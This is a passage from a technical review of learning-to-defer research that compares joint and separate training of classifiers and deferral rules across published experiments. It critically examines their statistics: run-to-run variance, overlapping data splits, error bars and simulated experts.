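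The researchers used two datasets. In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers sort images of galaxies into five classes. The researchers trained on 10,000 images and tested on 4,000, with one volunteer's label as the human answer and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers as the truth. CAMELYON16 consists of microscope slides of lymph nodes, some of which contain breast cancer that has spread. The human answers came from a panel of pathologists who had judged 127 of the slides under realistic time pressure, and the true labels came from a pathologist with unlimited time. The researchers used another 270 slides without panel answers for pretraining.

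The table shows how much joint training reduced cost for the value-of-information design, as a percentage of the cost under fixed training. It lists the smallest, average and largest reductions across query prices from 0 to 0.2. A negative value means that cost was higher under joint training.

| Data | Layers | Hidden units | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | 1 | – | 21.8 | 38.9 | 73.3 |
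| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 50 | 2.13 | 9.02 | 14.0 |
| Galaxy Zoo | 2 | 100 | −1.05 | 8.89 | 13.5 |
| CAMELYON16 | 1 | – | −3.10 | 4.51 | 10.4 |
| CAMELYON16, false negatives cost double | 1 | – | −1.26 | 5.13 | 15.2 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| CAMELYON16, false negatives cost double | 2 | 20 | −0.80 | 1.91 | 4.85 |
| CAMELYON16 | 2 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 2.31 |
| CAMELYON16, false negatives cost double | 2 | 50 | −0.67 | 1.70 | 2.28 |

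Wilder and colleagues write that the joint models "uniformly outperform or tie" the fixed ones, but in five of the nine rows joint training did worse at one or more prices, even though the researchers chose the best of several joint models at each price. The average of 0.03% may be a misprint. With a minimum of zero and a maximum of 2.31%, it is possible only if they tested dozens of prices and found almost no gain at nearly all of them.

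That figure matters for the claim that joint training helps more when errors have unequal costs. Doubling the cost of false negatives raised the average reduction from 0.03% to 1.70% in the 50-unit model, but only from 4.51% to 5.13% in the one-layer model and from 1.82% to 1.91% in the 20-unit model. Results for the discriminative design support the claim better. With 50 units, joint and fixed training performed equally when error costs were equal, and joint training had up to 10% lower cost when they were unequal.

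The researchers describe all the differences they plotted on Galaxy Zoo as statistically significant, and say the same of the discriminative models on CAMELYON16, with *p* below 0.001 in a Student t-test. (A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good.) It is hard to see how this can hold for the 50-unit models that they call tied. Some of the value-of-information comparisons on CAMELYON16 did not reach significance, which they attribute to having only 127 slides. They say the larger differences "approach significance", and give *p* below 0.15 for the largest difference in each of two comparisons, one with doubled false-negative costs and one with 20 hidden units. This is weak evidence, because a gap that large could appear at a given price up to about one time in seven even if the methods were equally good,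 and selecting the prices with the widest gaps makes a chance result more likely.

There is some evidence that joint training changed the models as intended. On CAMELYON16, about 68% of the human errors fell in a group containing 10% of the cases. The fixed model erred on 29% of this group and the joint model on none. In exchange, the joint model made more errors in a group where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, cost fell by 2%. The difficult group contains about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides.

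### Why a weaker model should gain more

If a model has enough capacity to learn the whole task, it matters little which cases the training objective prioritises. A weaker model has to make mistakes on some cases, and the objective determines which ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, 60 are type A and 40 are type B. A small model can master either type but not both, and is right half the time on the other. The expert is perfect on type A and guesses on type B. If the model is trained for its own accuracy, it learns type A and gets 80 cases right. Deferring to the expert cannot improve on this, because the model's mistakes are all on type B, where the expert only guesses. With team training, the model would learn type B and defer type A, and all 100 cases would be right. If an error costs 1 and a query to the expert costs *k* = 0.1, the cost per case falls from 0.20 to 0.06, all of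 it for queries. A larger model that can master both types makes no errors without the expert, so team training would not improve it.

Charusaie and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with two labels. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Let *d<sub>h</sub>* be the VC dimension of the classifiers and *d<sub>r</sub>* that of the deferral rules. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, take the most that separate training can lose to joint training on any data and with any expert. For the most favourable families with those dimensions, this worst-case loss Δ satisfies

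$$\frac{1}{d_h+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d_r}{d_h}$$

The lower bound holds for every family. For straight lines in a plane, separate training therefore loses at least 25 percentage points on some combination of data and expert. For linear classifiers with ten inputs, which have a VC dimension of 11, the figure is about 8 points. The upper bound is useful only if the classifier is much more complex than the deferral rule. In many neural-network experiments the two are similar in size or share a network, so the upper bound is around 100 points. Since the lower bound is close to zero for such large networks, the theorem puts almost no limits on how much they could gain.

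Charusaie and colleagues trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the deferral rule the same size.

The value-of-information results of Wilder and colleagues mostly show the same larger gains for weaker models. On Galaxy Zoo, the average reduction fell from 38.9% with one layer to about 9% with two, although increasing the hidden units from 50 to 100 made almost no difference. The discriminative results on CAMELYON16 also fit, with reductions of up to 20% for one layer, up to 15% for two layers of 20 units, and none for 50 units. On Galaxy Zoo, however, joint training reduced the discriminative design's cost by 10–15% with one layer and by 29% with two. A one-layer model usually starts from a higher cost, so the absolute reductions may have been closer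 than these percentages suggest, but the result still counts against a simple rule that weaker models gain more.

Small models are also common where data are scarce, because large ones would overfit. Team training is difficult in these settings because it needs cases with expert answers. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Charusaie and colleagues provided expert answers for only part of the training set. Separate training performed better when most images lacked expert answers. Pretraining the joint system's classifier on all the images narrowed the gap, but separate training still performed better when expert answers were fewest. A hospital with a small dataset could therefore have a model that should benefit from team training but too few expert answers to train it that way.

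### A capacity test with rewards

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) varied model capacity in a different kind of task. Their systems choose an action and learn from records that show only the reward for the action someone took. A shop, for example, knows whether a customer bought at the price it offered, but not whether they would have bought at other prices. In the experiments, a correct choice earned 1, an incorrect one earned 0, and each query to a human cost a fixed amount. Their two-stage system corresponds to the separate-training baseline.

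The capacity test used images labelled by 18 crowd workers. The table shows total reward on the test set, with standard errors over ten runs. An earlier paper, *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021), also reports the experiment.

| Model | Model alone | Two-stage | Joint | Joint minus two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden units | 66.5 ± 1.1 | 77.1 ± 0.7 | 79.2 ± 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2 hidden units with ReLU | 66.9 ± 1.2 | 75.9 ± 1.6 | 77.7 ± 1.3 | 1.8 |
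| 8 hidden units | 77.7 ± 1.0 | 86.3 ± 0.7 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 0.1 |

With eight units, the benefit of joint training disappears, as the capacity argument predicts, while the benefit of having humans on the team remains large, at almost 9. But the results are too noisy to establish whether the benefit of joint training depends on capacity. The numbers of workers and labels imply a test set of about 105 images, so the largest gain is equivalent to about two images. If the runs were independent, the gain of 2.1 has a standard error of about 1.2, and the fall from 2.1 to 0.1 has a standard error of about 1.7. Comparing the methods on the same splits might give smaller standard errors, but they can't be calculated from the published figures.

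Gao and colleagues also varied the price of a query, using about 300 test sentences taken from biomedical papers and labelled by five crowd workers. Joint training earned 18.8 more than two-stage training when queries were free, 6.2 more at a price of 0.05 and 8.7 more at 0.1. At 0.3 and 0.5, the difference was close to zero because both systems relied almost entirely on the model.

Most of the 18.8-unit gap between the joint and two-stage systems probably reflects a poor deferral rule in the two-stage system. With free queries, asking a human every time earned 250.3, and the joint system earned the same. The two-stage system earned 231.5, barely more than the model alone, so its rule must have left most decisions to the model, which was weaker than the human. The joint system also earned more at a query price of 0.1 (239.7) than at 0.05 (237.5). Since the system trained at the higher price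 would have earned at least as much at the lower one, training must have missed a better solution at 0.05. Differences of two or three units between methods are therefore hard to interpret.

With a much larger image network, ResNet-18, joint and two-stage training earned identical rewards on CIFAR-10H at all three training-set sizes, which is consistent with the capacity argument for a strong model. The researchers then added a correction for cases in which humans almost always choose the same action, treating that action as the right one. Both systems improved, and the joint system moved ahead by 8 to 9 correct decisions, or 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points depending on the size of the test set. Each difference is only about 1 to 1.5 standard errors if the runs are independent. The results are compatible with a small gain from joint training even with a fairly large network.

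### Large pretrained models

Language models are a harder test because even a small one has far more capacity than the networks above. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) tested two of Google's PaLM-2 models. The smaller model, Gecko, answers every question first and passes it to the larger model, Otter, if its confidence is too low. They measured cost as the computation used to run Gecko on every question and Otter on the questions Gecko defers.

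Ordinary fine-tuning trains the small model on every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answers. The new method skips tokens that both the small and the large model currently predict wrongly, so that the small model does not use capacity on tokens neither can handle. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, this raised accuracy by about two percentage points for the same computation. The reported saving in computation for the same accuracy is less clear, because one passage gives 13% at 87% accuracy and another gives 50% at 86%.

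The result shows that training a pretrained model for its role in a team can still help, but it does not directly test specialisation. The method keeps tokens in the training data that the large model gets right and the small one gets wrong. In learning to defer, the small model's errors on those tokens would matter least, because it could defer to the large model. The small model also often improved when it answered every question itself, which suggests that part of the gain came from removing unhelpful training data.

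No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared joint and separate training for a large pretrained model working with human experts. Theoretical work from those years tends to keep such models fixed. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) recommends training only the deferral rule for large language models, because retraining the models takes so many resources. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) criticises joint training for overlooking practical constraints. An organisation that lacks the resources to retrain its model cannot benefit from joint training, however large the gain.

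### Fraud alerts with unequal error costs

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) reports that its method, DeCCaF, reduced the cost of errors in fraud detection by an average of 8.4%. DeCCaF divides alerts about suspicious bank-account applications between a classifier and nine simulated analysts, whose chance of error depends on the details of each application. It trains the classifier separately from a single model that predicts when each analyst will be right. A solver then finds the best division of each batch of alerts within everyone's workload limit.

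The researchers tested six scenarios, combining two alert thresholds with three cost ratios. The lower threshold wrongly flags 15% of honest applications and the higher one 5%. Each scenario had 25 variations, from five training seeds and five sets of workload limits. Each analyst and the classifier had to handle about a tenth of the alerts. The reported costs exclude the analysts' time.

The costs in the table are per 100 alerts, counting each missed fraud as 1. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals. One-vs-all is Verma and colleagues' multi-expert method, adapted to unequal costs and workload limits.

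| Honest applications flagged | Cost of missed fraud relative to false alarm | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF | Reduction from one-vs-all | DeCCaF wins over one-vs-all, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 times | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.84 ± 0.06 | 0.79 ± 0.04 | 6.0% | 13 |
| 5% | 18 times | 4.0 ± 0.2 | 3.63 ± 0.07 | 3.40 ± 0.04 | 6.3% | 19 |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 12.2 ± 0.2 | 11.13 ± 0.04 | 10.2 ± 0.2 | 8.4% | 24 |
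| 15% | 88 times | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.87 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.03 | 14.9% | 21 |
| 15% | 18 times | 3.5 ± 0.1 | 3.55 ± 0.03 | 3.19 ± 0.03 | 10.1% | 25 |
| 15% | 3.5 times | 6.0 ± 0.1 | 5.23 ± 0.08 | 4.85 ± 0.09 | 7.3% | 24 |

Alves and colleagues do not say which baseline the 8.4% refers to. One-vs-all is the closest match, with an average reduction of 8.8% calculated from the table. DeCCaF also beat two simpler baselines in all six scenarios, with average costs 18–31% lower than leaving every alert to the classifier and 18–82% lower than rejecting every flagged application. In the researchers' test, DeCCaF's advantage over one-vs-all was significant in five scenarios and inconclusive in the first. That test treats the 25 variations as independent, although they share only five training seeds.

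One-vs-all was also an undemanding baseline here, since it did no better on average than random assignment in three of the six scenarios. The table also shows how percentages can mislead. The largest relative reduction, 14.9%, saved 0.13 per 100 alerts, while the 8.4% reduction in the third row saved 0.93.

DeCCaF and one-vs-all used the same separately trained classifier, so none of this gain came from joint training. It came from predicting the analysts' errors better, dividing the alerts better, or both. Alves and colleagues argue against joint training for such work because a classifier that specialises in the cases it is likely to keep will be weakest on the cases meant for analysts, and it may have to decide those too when analysts are away. Their experiments do not include a jointly trained classifier, so they do not show how large this risk is.

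### Training for the team's utility

In the studies above, the system decides whether to consult a human. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, considered a human who sees the model's recommendation and its confidence, and then either accepts it or solves the case personally. A correct decision earns 1 and a mistake loses β. Solving the case costs an effort *e*, whatever the result. If the human is right with probability *a* and trusts the model's stated confidence, accepting is the better choice when that confidence is at least

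$$a-\frac{e}{1+\beta}$$

In the main experiments, the simulated human is always right. A correct answer earns 1, a mistake loses 1, and having the human solve a case subtracts 0.5, so the threshold is 0.75 and a human who solves every case earns 0.5 per case. The researchers first trained each classifier for its own accuracy, then retrained it for the team's expected utility. They tested a linear model and a small neural network on two synthetic and four real datasets, with 50 random splits for each of the 12 model-dataset combinations.

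Expected utility changed by between −0.027 and +0.102 per case, with an average gain of about 0.04. But this measure uses the probability that the model gives to the correct label, not the result of the decision. If the model is right with 80% confidence and the human accepts, the case scores 0.6. At 95% confidence it scores 0.9, although the decision is the same. Bansal and colleagues also measured empirical utility, which is based on the results of the team's decisions on the test cases, and it fell by 0.019 to 0.075 per case in all eight combinations with real data.

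On the credit-risk dataset, retraining the linear classifier raised expected utility, the training objective, from 0.487 to 0.500 but lowered the team's empirical utility from 0.575 to 0.500. The model had learned to be uncertain about everything, so the human solved every case. For predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, both measures also end at 0.500 with both types of model.

Poor optimisation did not fully explain the fall in empirical utility. The researchers reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear classifier with the highest expected utility, but empirical utility still fell on five of the six datasets.

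Empirical utility sometimes rose even when the model was not weak. On one synthetic dataset, the neural network classified every case correctly before retraining, yet the team's utility was only 0.854 instead of 1. The network's confidence was below the threshold on about 29% of cases, and solving them took human effort, which lowered the utility. Retraining raised the team's utility to 0.911, even though it lowered the network's own accuracy by ten percentage points. The capacity argument concerns errors that a model cannot avoid, but low confidence can also reduce the team's utility when the model makes no errors.

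The gains also depended on the penalty for a mistake. With linear models, raising it from 1 to 5 reduced the gain in expected utility on three of the six datasets and increased it on the other three. On hospital mortality prediction, the gain fell from 0.066 to zero. A higher penalty raises the confidence threshold, so the human solves more cases and the model has less influence on the result. The largest increase was on a set of German credit records, where the gain rose from zero to 0.118. Retraining there raised expected utility from 0.367 to 0.485, still below the 0.5 of a human who solves every case. The declines are consistent with the larger gains that Wilder and colleagues found with unequal penalties, because that study raised the penalty for only one kind of error. Training can then reduce those errors by allowing more of the other kind, whereas a higher penalty for every error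 mainly shifts cases to the human.

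## Variation across training seeds and data splits

Training the same system twice usually gives two different accuracies. A gain of one percentage point over separate training means little unless these differences are much smaller. Some learning-to-defer systems give nearly the same result every time, while others vary by several points. Most papers repeat each experiment only three to ten times.

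### What changes between runs

A neural network starts from random weights and trains on small batches of cases in random order. Any data augmentation is random too. The seed usually fixes all of these choices. Researchers may also divide the data into new training and test sets for each run.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the sampling of the data, the initial weights and the choice of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) all have a marked effect on benchmark results. Ideally, researchers would vary everything in each run and search for good hyperparameters again each time, but this takes a lot of computation. A procedure that searched for hyperparameters only once needed 51 times less computation, and it came closer to the ideal when it varied more of the other sources.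 Varying more sources makes individual results more scattered, but if every run uses the same split, the average includes whatever luck came with that split, and further runs can't remove it.

A ± figure covers only what the researchers varied. In the Covertype experiment, Montreuil and colleagues kept the same data split and the same five pretrained experts and changed only the training seed. The standard deviations of system accuracy were 0.3 points or less. Bary and colleagues changed the split as well. On their skin-lesion data, HAM10000, the accuracy of the best simulated expert had a standard deviation of 0.59 points. Simulated experts aren't trained, so that variation must have come from the choice of test images and the expert's random answers. An ordinary classifier varied by 0.62 to 1.12 points on the same data.

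Some experiments have other sources of randomness. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system learns from cases that arrive one at a time, and receives feedback only on whether the answer it used was right. It sometimes has to choose at random to discover which experts are good. In the experiment on news articles, it did so half the time for the first 400 articles and about 3% of the time by the 100,000th. The basic algorithm always starts with all its weights at zero, so its runs differ because of these random choices and the experts' guesses.

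### Why joint training can be less stable

In joint training, the deferral rule can affect how much the classifier learns from each case, and the classifier's performance affects the deferral rule. A small early advantage for either the classifier or the expert can then grow until the system never defers or always defers.

The mixture-of-experts loss, which Mozannar and Sontag adapted from the 2018 method of Madras and colleagues, shows how this happens. For one case it is

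$$\text{loss}=(1-q)\,(-\log p_y)+q\,\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}$$

Here *q* is the weight on the expert, between 0 and 1, and *p<sub>y</sub>* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Training lowers *q* where the classifier's loss, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, is smaller than the expert's average error. As the network memorises the training data, its loss approaches zero while the expert's error rate stays the same, so *q* keeps falling. Mozannar and Sontag say this is why the method learned never to defer on CIFAR-10.

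The same loss could also push a system the other way. An untrained classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of −log 0.1, or about 2.3, while the loss from the expert's error is at most 1. Early training therefore favours deferring on every case, even those the expert gets wrong. The factor 1 − *q* also scales the classifier's training signal. If *q* gets close to 1 before the classifier has learned much, the classifier almost stops learning, and the loss puts little pressure on the system to stop deferring. The outcome depends on which part learns faster, which the initial weights and batch order can influence.

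Another loss led to full deferral in all three of Montreuil and colleagues' experiments on real data. It rewards the total probability that the system puts on correct answers, whether from the classifier or an expert. The training signal for the correct class is proportional to that class's current probability, so it is very weak when the probability is near zero. On CIFAR-10, all four runs settled on deferring every input within the first few epochs. System accuracy was 70.3% with a standard deviation of 0.0, because every run failed in the same way.

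A collapse in only some of the runs is harder to notice. On CIFAR-10H with twenty annotators, Montreuil and colleagues report that the classifier trained with the cross-entropy loss had a mean accuracy of 74.2%, with a standard deviation of 33.1 points over five runs. Four runs at 89%, its usual accuracy, and one at 15% would give these figures. Coverage averaged 18.3% with a standard deviation of 10.3 points, which fits four runs at about 23% and one that deferred every image. Yet system accuracy averaged 95.1% with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, because the annotators were accurate enough to make up for the classifier's failure. Each run used different annotators, so the training seed may not have been the only cause.

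Initial weights can also determine which expert a system rates highest. The PiCCE loss rewards only the correct expert with the highest score and lowers the scores of the other correct experts. If two experts are equally good, the system can permanently favor the one that starts with a slightly higher score. Montreuil and colleagues tested this with artificial data in which the best of four experts depended on the region. Over three seeds, systems trained with PiCCE chose the best expert in 66% of deferred cases on average, but in only 50% with one of the seeds. With four of the five other losses, the system always chose the best expert.

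In the 2025 experiments of Bary and colleagues, results varied most for the method of Hemmer and colleagues, another mixture-of-experts approach. Trained from scratch on CIFAR-10H, it reached 96.31 ± 1.82% with ResNet-18 and 97.29 ± 2.79% with VGG-11, where ± is the standard deviation over five seeds. For the method of Verma and colleagues, also trained from scratch, the standard deviation was 0.04 points or less. One bad run could explain the VGG-11 figure, since four runs at 98.5% and one at 92.3% would produce it. Both methods deferred every image, so the spread reflects which experts the system chose.

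Starting from a pretrained classifier reduced the spread of the Hemmer method on CIFAR-10H to between 0.08 and 0.71 points, but on HAM10000 it raised the standard deviations from 0.2–0.8 points to 1.1–1.6. When trained from scratch on HAM10000, the jointly trained systems varied no more than the ordinary classifier. Joint training can be unstable, but how unstable depends on the loss and the data.

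Accuracy can also be stable across runs while the experts' workload varies widely. On CIFAR-10H, the training-free rule of Bary and colleagues had standard deviations of only 0.04 to 0.21 percentage points in accuracy, but 8 to 18 points in the share of images it deferred. An organisation that used a single run to decide how many experts to hire could hire far too many or too few.

### How many runs papers use

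The table lists the number of runs in five papers and what their error bars mean.

| Paper | Experiment | Runs | What changed | Meaning of ± or error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | Synthetic data | 200 | Generated data | 95% interval |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | CIFAR-10H | 10 | Data split | Not stated |
| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | Hate speech | 5 | Data split | Not stated |
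| Mozannar and Sontag, 2020 | Chest X-rays | 10 | Simulated expert's answers | Standard deviation |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Synthetic data | 10 | Generated data | Standard error in the plot; not stated in the text |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Real data | 5 | Data split | Not stated |
| Bary and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10H and HAM10000 | 5 | Seed, data split and expert answers | Standard deviation |
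| Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10 and Covertype | 4 | Training seed | Standard deviation |
| Montreuil and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10H | 5 | Annotators | Standard deviation |
| Dang and colleagues, 2026 | Online deferral | 5 | Independent runs | Standard deviation |

Recent papers describe their error bars more clearly than earlier ones, but they do not use more runs. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) averages three trials and reports no measure of spread.

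An undefined ± matters because a standard deviation over five runs is 2.2 times as large as the standard error of their average. Bary and colleagues define the symbol in their tables, but they don't say what it means when they give the training-free rule's average shortfall on CIFAR-10H as 0.29 ± 0.16 points. If 0.16 is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.6. If it is the standard deviation of the individual differences, the average is considerably more certain.

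### A worked example: hate speech

Mozannar and Sontag also tested their method on 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The simulated expert's error rate depended on whether a language model identified the tweet as African-American English. The researchers used 60% of the tweets for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. For one of their three simulated experts, they report the following system accuracies:

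| System | System accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Team-trained | 92.91 ± 0.17 |
| Confidence baseline (separate training) | 92.42 ± 0.40 |
| Ordinary classifier with an ideal deferral rule | 93.22 ± 0.11 |

The gain over separate training is 0.49 points. Suppose that ± is a standard deviation and that the five splits and the two systems are independent. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17^2+0.40^2}{5}}\approx 0.19$$

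With so few runs, the standard deviations are themselves uncertain, so a 95% interval has to extend about 2.5 standard errors on either side of the difference. The interval runs from 0.0 to about 1.0 points, so the gain is borderline statistically significant.

If ± is a standard error, it already includes the division by five, so the standard error of the difference is 0.43 and the interval runs from −0.6 to 1.6. The same published figures could indicate a nearly significant gain or no clear evidence of one, depending on what ± means.

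Five runs are too few to show that team training is more consistent, even though its ± is less than half as large. The standard deviation calculated from five independent runs can easily be half or one and a half times the true value. A measured standard deviation of 0.40 is compatible with a true one anywhere from 0.24 to 1.15, and 0.17 with anything from 0.10 to 0.49.

Mozannar and Sontag treat the result as a tie and suggest that both methods perform optimally. The last row of the table supports this reading. The system in that row combines a classifier trained in the ordinary way with a deferral rule that uses the expert's error rates and the group of each tweet. It beats the team-trained system by 0.31 points without any joint training of the classifier. Even if the gain of 0.49 points is real, a better deferral rule could account for all of it.

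### Correcting for overlapping splits

The calculation above treats the five splits as independent, but all five come from the same tweets. Two training sets share about 60% of their tweets on average, and two test sets share about 30%. If one method happens to do better on these 24,783 tweets, it will tend to do better in every split.

Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction for this in *Inference for the Generalization Error* (2003). Suppose that the results from any two splits have a correlation ρ. The variation between splits then understates the uncertainty of their average, because it leaves out whatever all the splits have in common. For *J* splits with a measured variance *s*², the variance of the average is approximately

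$$\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2$$

Nobody can measure ρ reliably from a single dataset. Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the test set's share of the training and test cases together, which turns the second term into the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. For the hate-speech experiment, the factor becomes

$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{0.3}{0.6}=0.7$$

in place of 1/5. The standard error rises from 0.19 to 0.36 points, and the 95% interval now runs from about −0.4 to 1.4. If the two methods were equally good, a difference this large would appear almost a quarter of the time. This is only an illustration, because the correction is meant for differences measured split by split, and the paper gives a separate spread for each system. It also uses the more favourable reading, in which ± is a standard deviation.

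With hundreds of splits, the 1/5 term would shrink almost to zero, but the 0.3/0.6 term would remain. The standard error would still be about 0.31 points, giving an interval from −0.1 to 1.1, which includes zero. Only more tweets could reduce the standard error much further.

The evidence for the 1.2-point gain on CIFAR-10H is stronger. Each of the ten splits divided the annotated images in half, so the factor is 1/10 + 1, or 1.1. If ± is a standard deviation, the interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.3 points. This is probably too wide, because both systems also trained on 50,000 other images that were the same in every split. Counting those as training data narrows the interval to between 0.8 and 1.6 points. If ± is a standard error, however, the interval includes zero whether or not those images are counted.

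### Pairing runs and what five of them can detect

Researchers can reduce the noise by running both methods on the same splits and comparing them one split at a time. If a test set happens to contain many difficult cases, both methods will score lower, but the difference between them may hardly change. With standard deviations *s*<sub>A</sub> and *s*<sub>B</sub> for the two methods and a correlation *r* between their results, the standard deviation of the paired difference is

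$$s_{\text{diff}}=\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2-2r\,s_A s_B}$$

In a synthetic experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, their new loss had an error of 17.8 ± 1.0%, and the best earlier method had an error of 21.4 ± 1.1%. The best possible error, which involves no training, was 7.5 ± 1.0%, so differences between the generated datasets alone caused about as much variation as either method showed. If both methods did better and worse on the same datasets, a paired comparison would cancel much of this variation.

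Sharing a seed probably helps less than sharing a split, because two networks that start from the same weights soon diverge if they train on different losses. Sharing a pretrained classifier gives them more in common. Bary and colleagues used the same splits and expert answers for every method with a given seed, and the same pretrained classifiers for the training-free rule and the pretrained systems. Their regression on the number of expert labels uses the paired differences, but their main table gives only separate standard deviations, from which readers cannot calculate *r*.

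For the hate-speech result, pairing could reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 0.43 points, with no correlation between the two systems, to 0.23, with perfect correlation. Even then, the corrected interval would run from −0.04 to 1.02, which just includes zero.

The next table gives the smallest true gain that a paired experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, where detection means that the 95% interval excludes zero. It assumes independent runs. The last column uses a standard deviation of 0.5 points for the paired difference. This is close to the values for hate speech (0.43) and CIFAR-10H (0.47) if ± is a standard deviation and *r* is zero.

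| Runs | Detectable gain, in standard deviations of the difference | Detectable gain if that standard deviation is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Five independent runs are usually enough to detect a one-point gain between two stable systems, but not a half-point gain. The smallest detectable gain is 0.8 points for independent runs, but about 1.6 points for overlapping splits like those in the hate-speech experiment. Many papers report gains smaller than 1.6 points. For a method as variable as Hemmer's, even a large difference can be uncertain. With VGG-11 on CIFAR-10H, it trailed the Verma method by 2.34 points when both were trained from scratch, but an interval for that gap extends from −1.1 to 5.8 points if the systems are treated as independent.

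These calculations also assume that results scatter fairly evenly around their average, which is not true of a method that occasionally collapses. If training fails one time in ten, a set of five runs will contain no failure 59% of the time, and the method will look stable, with a small standard deviation and an average that is too high. Mozannar and colleagues kept the version of each model that performed best on validation data, which protects against a collapse late in training but doesn't help if a run never learned a useful classifier.

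## Variation across experts

Rerunning an experiment with a new seed usually leaves the expert unchanged, so the error bars describe how the system performs with that expert. Another expert might give a different result. For a clinic with one radiologist, an experiment with that radiologist is enough. Recommending a method for radiologists in general requires knowing how much the gain varies from one radiologist to the next, which an experiment with a single expert cannot measure.

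Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, describe the expert's answer as the result of two random draws:

$$E\sim P(E),\qquad m\sim P(m\mid x,y,E)$$

An expert's answer depends on two random draws. The first selects an expert *E* from a population, such as all the radiologists who might work at a hospital. The second produces that expert's answer *m* to a case *x* with true label *y*. Experiments often repeat the second draw while keeping the same expert.

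Whether deferral helps can depend on the choice of expert. In *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025) used a classifier that was right on 76.3% of CIFAR-10 images. Their main system gained 12.7 percentage points over this classifier with simulated experts who knew eight of the ten classes and 4.9 points with experts who knew five. With experts who knew two, it lost 3.6 points, although it could have matched the classifier by never deferring. The system's lead over one that treats all experts alike also varied, from 8.2 points with the two-class experts to 8.7 with the five-class experts and 3.4 with the eight-class experts.

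### How researchers simulate experts

Data from real experts are scarce, so most researchers simulate their experts. A system with several experts may send any case to any of them, so a full test needs every expert's answer to every test case. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) identified only two public datasets of real decisions suitable for training such a system. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with readings from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets labelled by 170 crowd workers, each of whom labelled about 87 tweets.

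One common design makes the expert perfect on *k* of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and has it guess on the rest. An expert who knows five classes is right 55% of the time. The expert's accuracy depends only on the class, so a deferral rule that can recognise the class can defer at almost exactly the right times. Real people also make mistakes on blurred or unusual images, which are often hard for the model as well. Leaving out these shared difficulties probably makes deferral look more useful than it would be with a person.

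Label noise is even simpler, since the program just replaces the true label with a wrong one at a fixed rate. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) uses a simulated expert of this kind on CIFAR-100, with 70% accuracy. The figure comes from a small check in which 20 people classified 15 images each and averaged 69% accuracy, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. The check supports the average but does not establish how much people differ, because chance alone would give a standard error of 2.7 points over 300 answers even if all 20 people were equally accurate. Constant noise also removes any specialisation, which is why the gain from team training shrank in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray experiment when the simulated radiologist was equally accurate on every image.

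Some researchers train a second model and use its predictions as the expert's answers. Madras and colleagues gave theirs extra input features, to represent information that only the human has. Alves and colleagues avoid this design because the two models learn from largely the same features, often with the same algorithm, and may agree too much. Suppose a model and an expert are each right on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent, at least one is right on 99% of cases, so a perfect deferral rule could gain nine points over the model. If half of the expert's errors fall on cases the model also gets wrong, it could gain at most five points.

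The 2020 experiment on CIFAR-10H drew the expert's answers from recorded human labels. This method preserves the difficulty of each image, but it mixes many people's answers into one expert. Several experts drawn from the same label counts would all have the same strengths, so there would be no reason to defer to one over another.

The most flexible design calculates a probability of error for each case from its details, then flips the true label with that probability. The simulated expert can therefore have specialities and biases, and can struggle with difficult cases. But the researcher still has to choose the formula, and real experts may not follow it.

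### The average annotator and the individual

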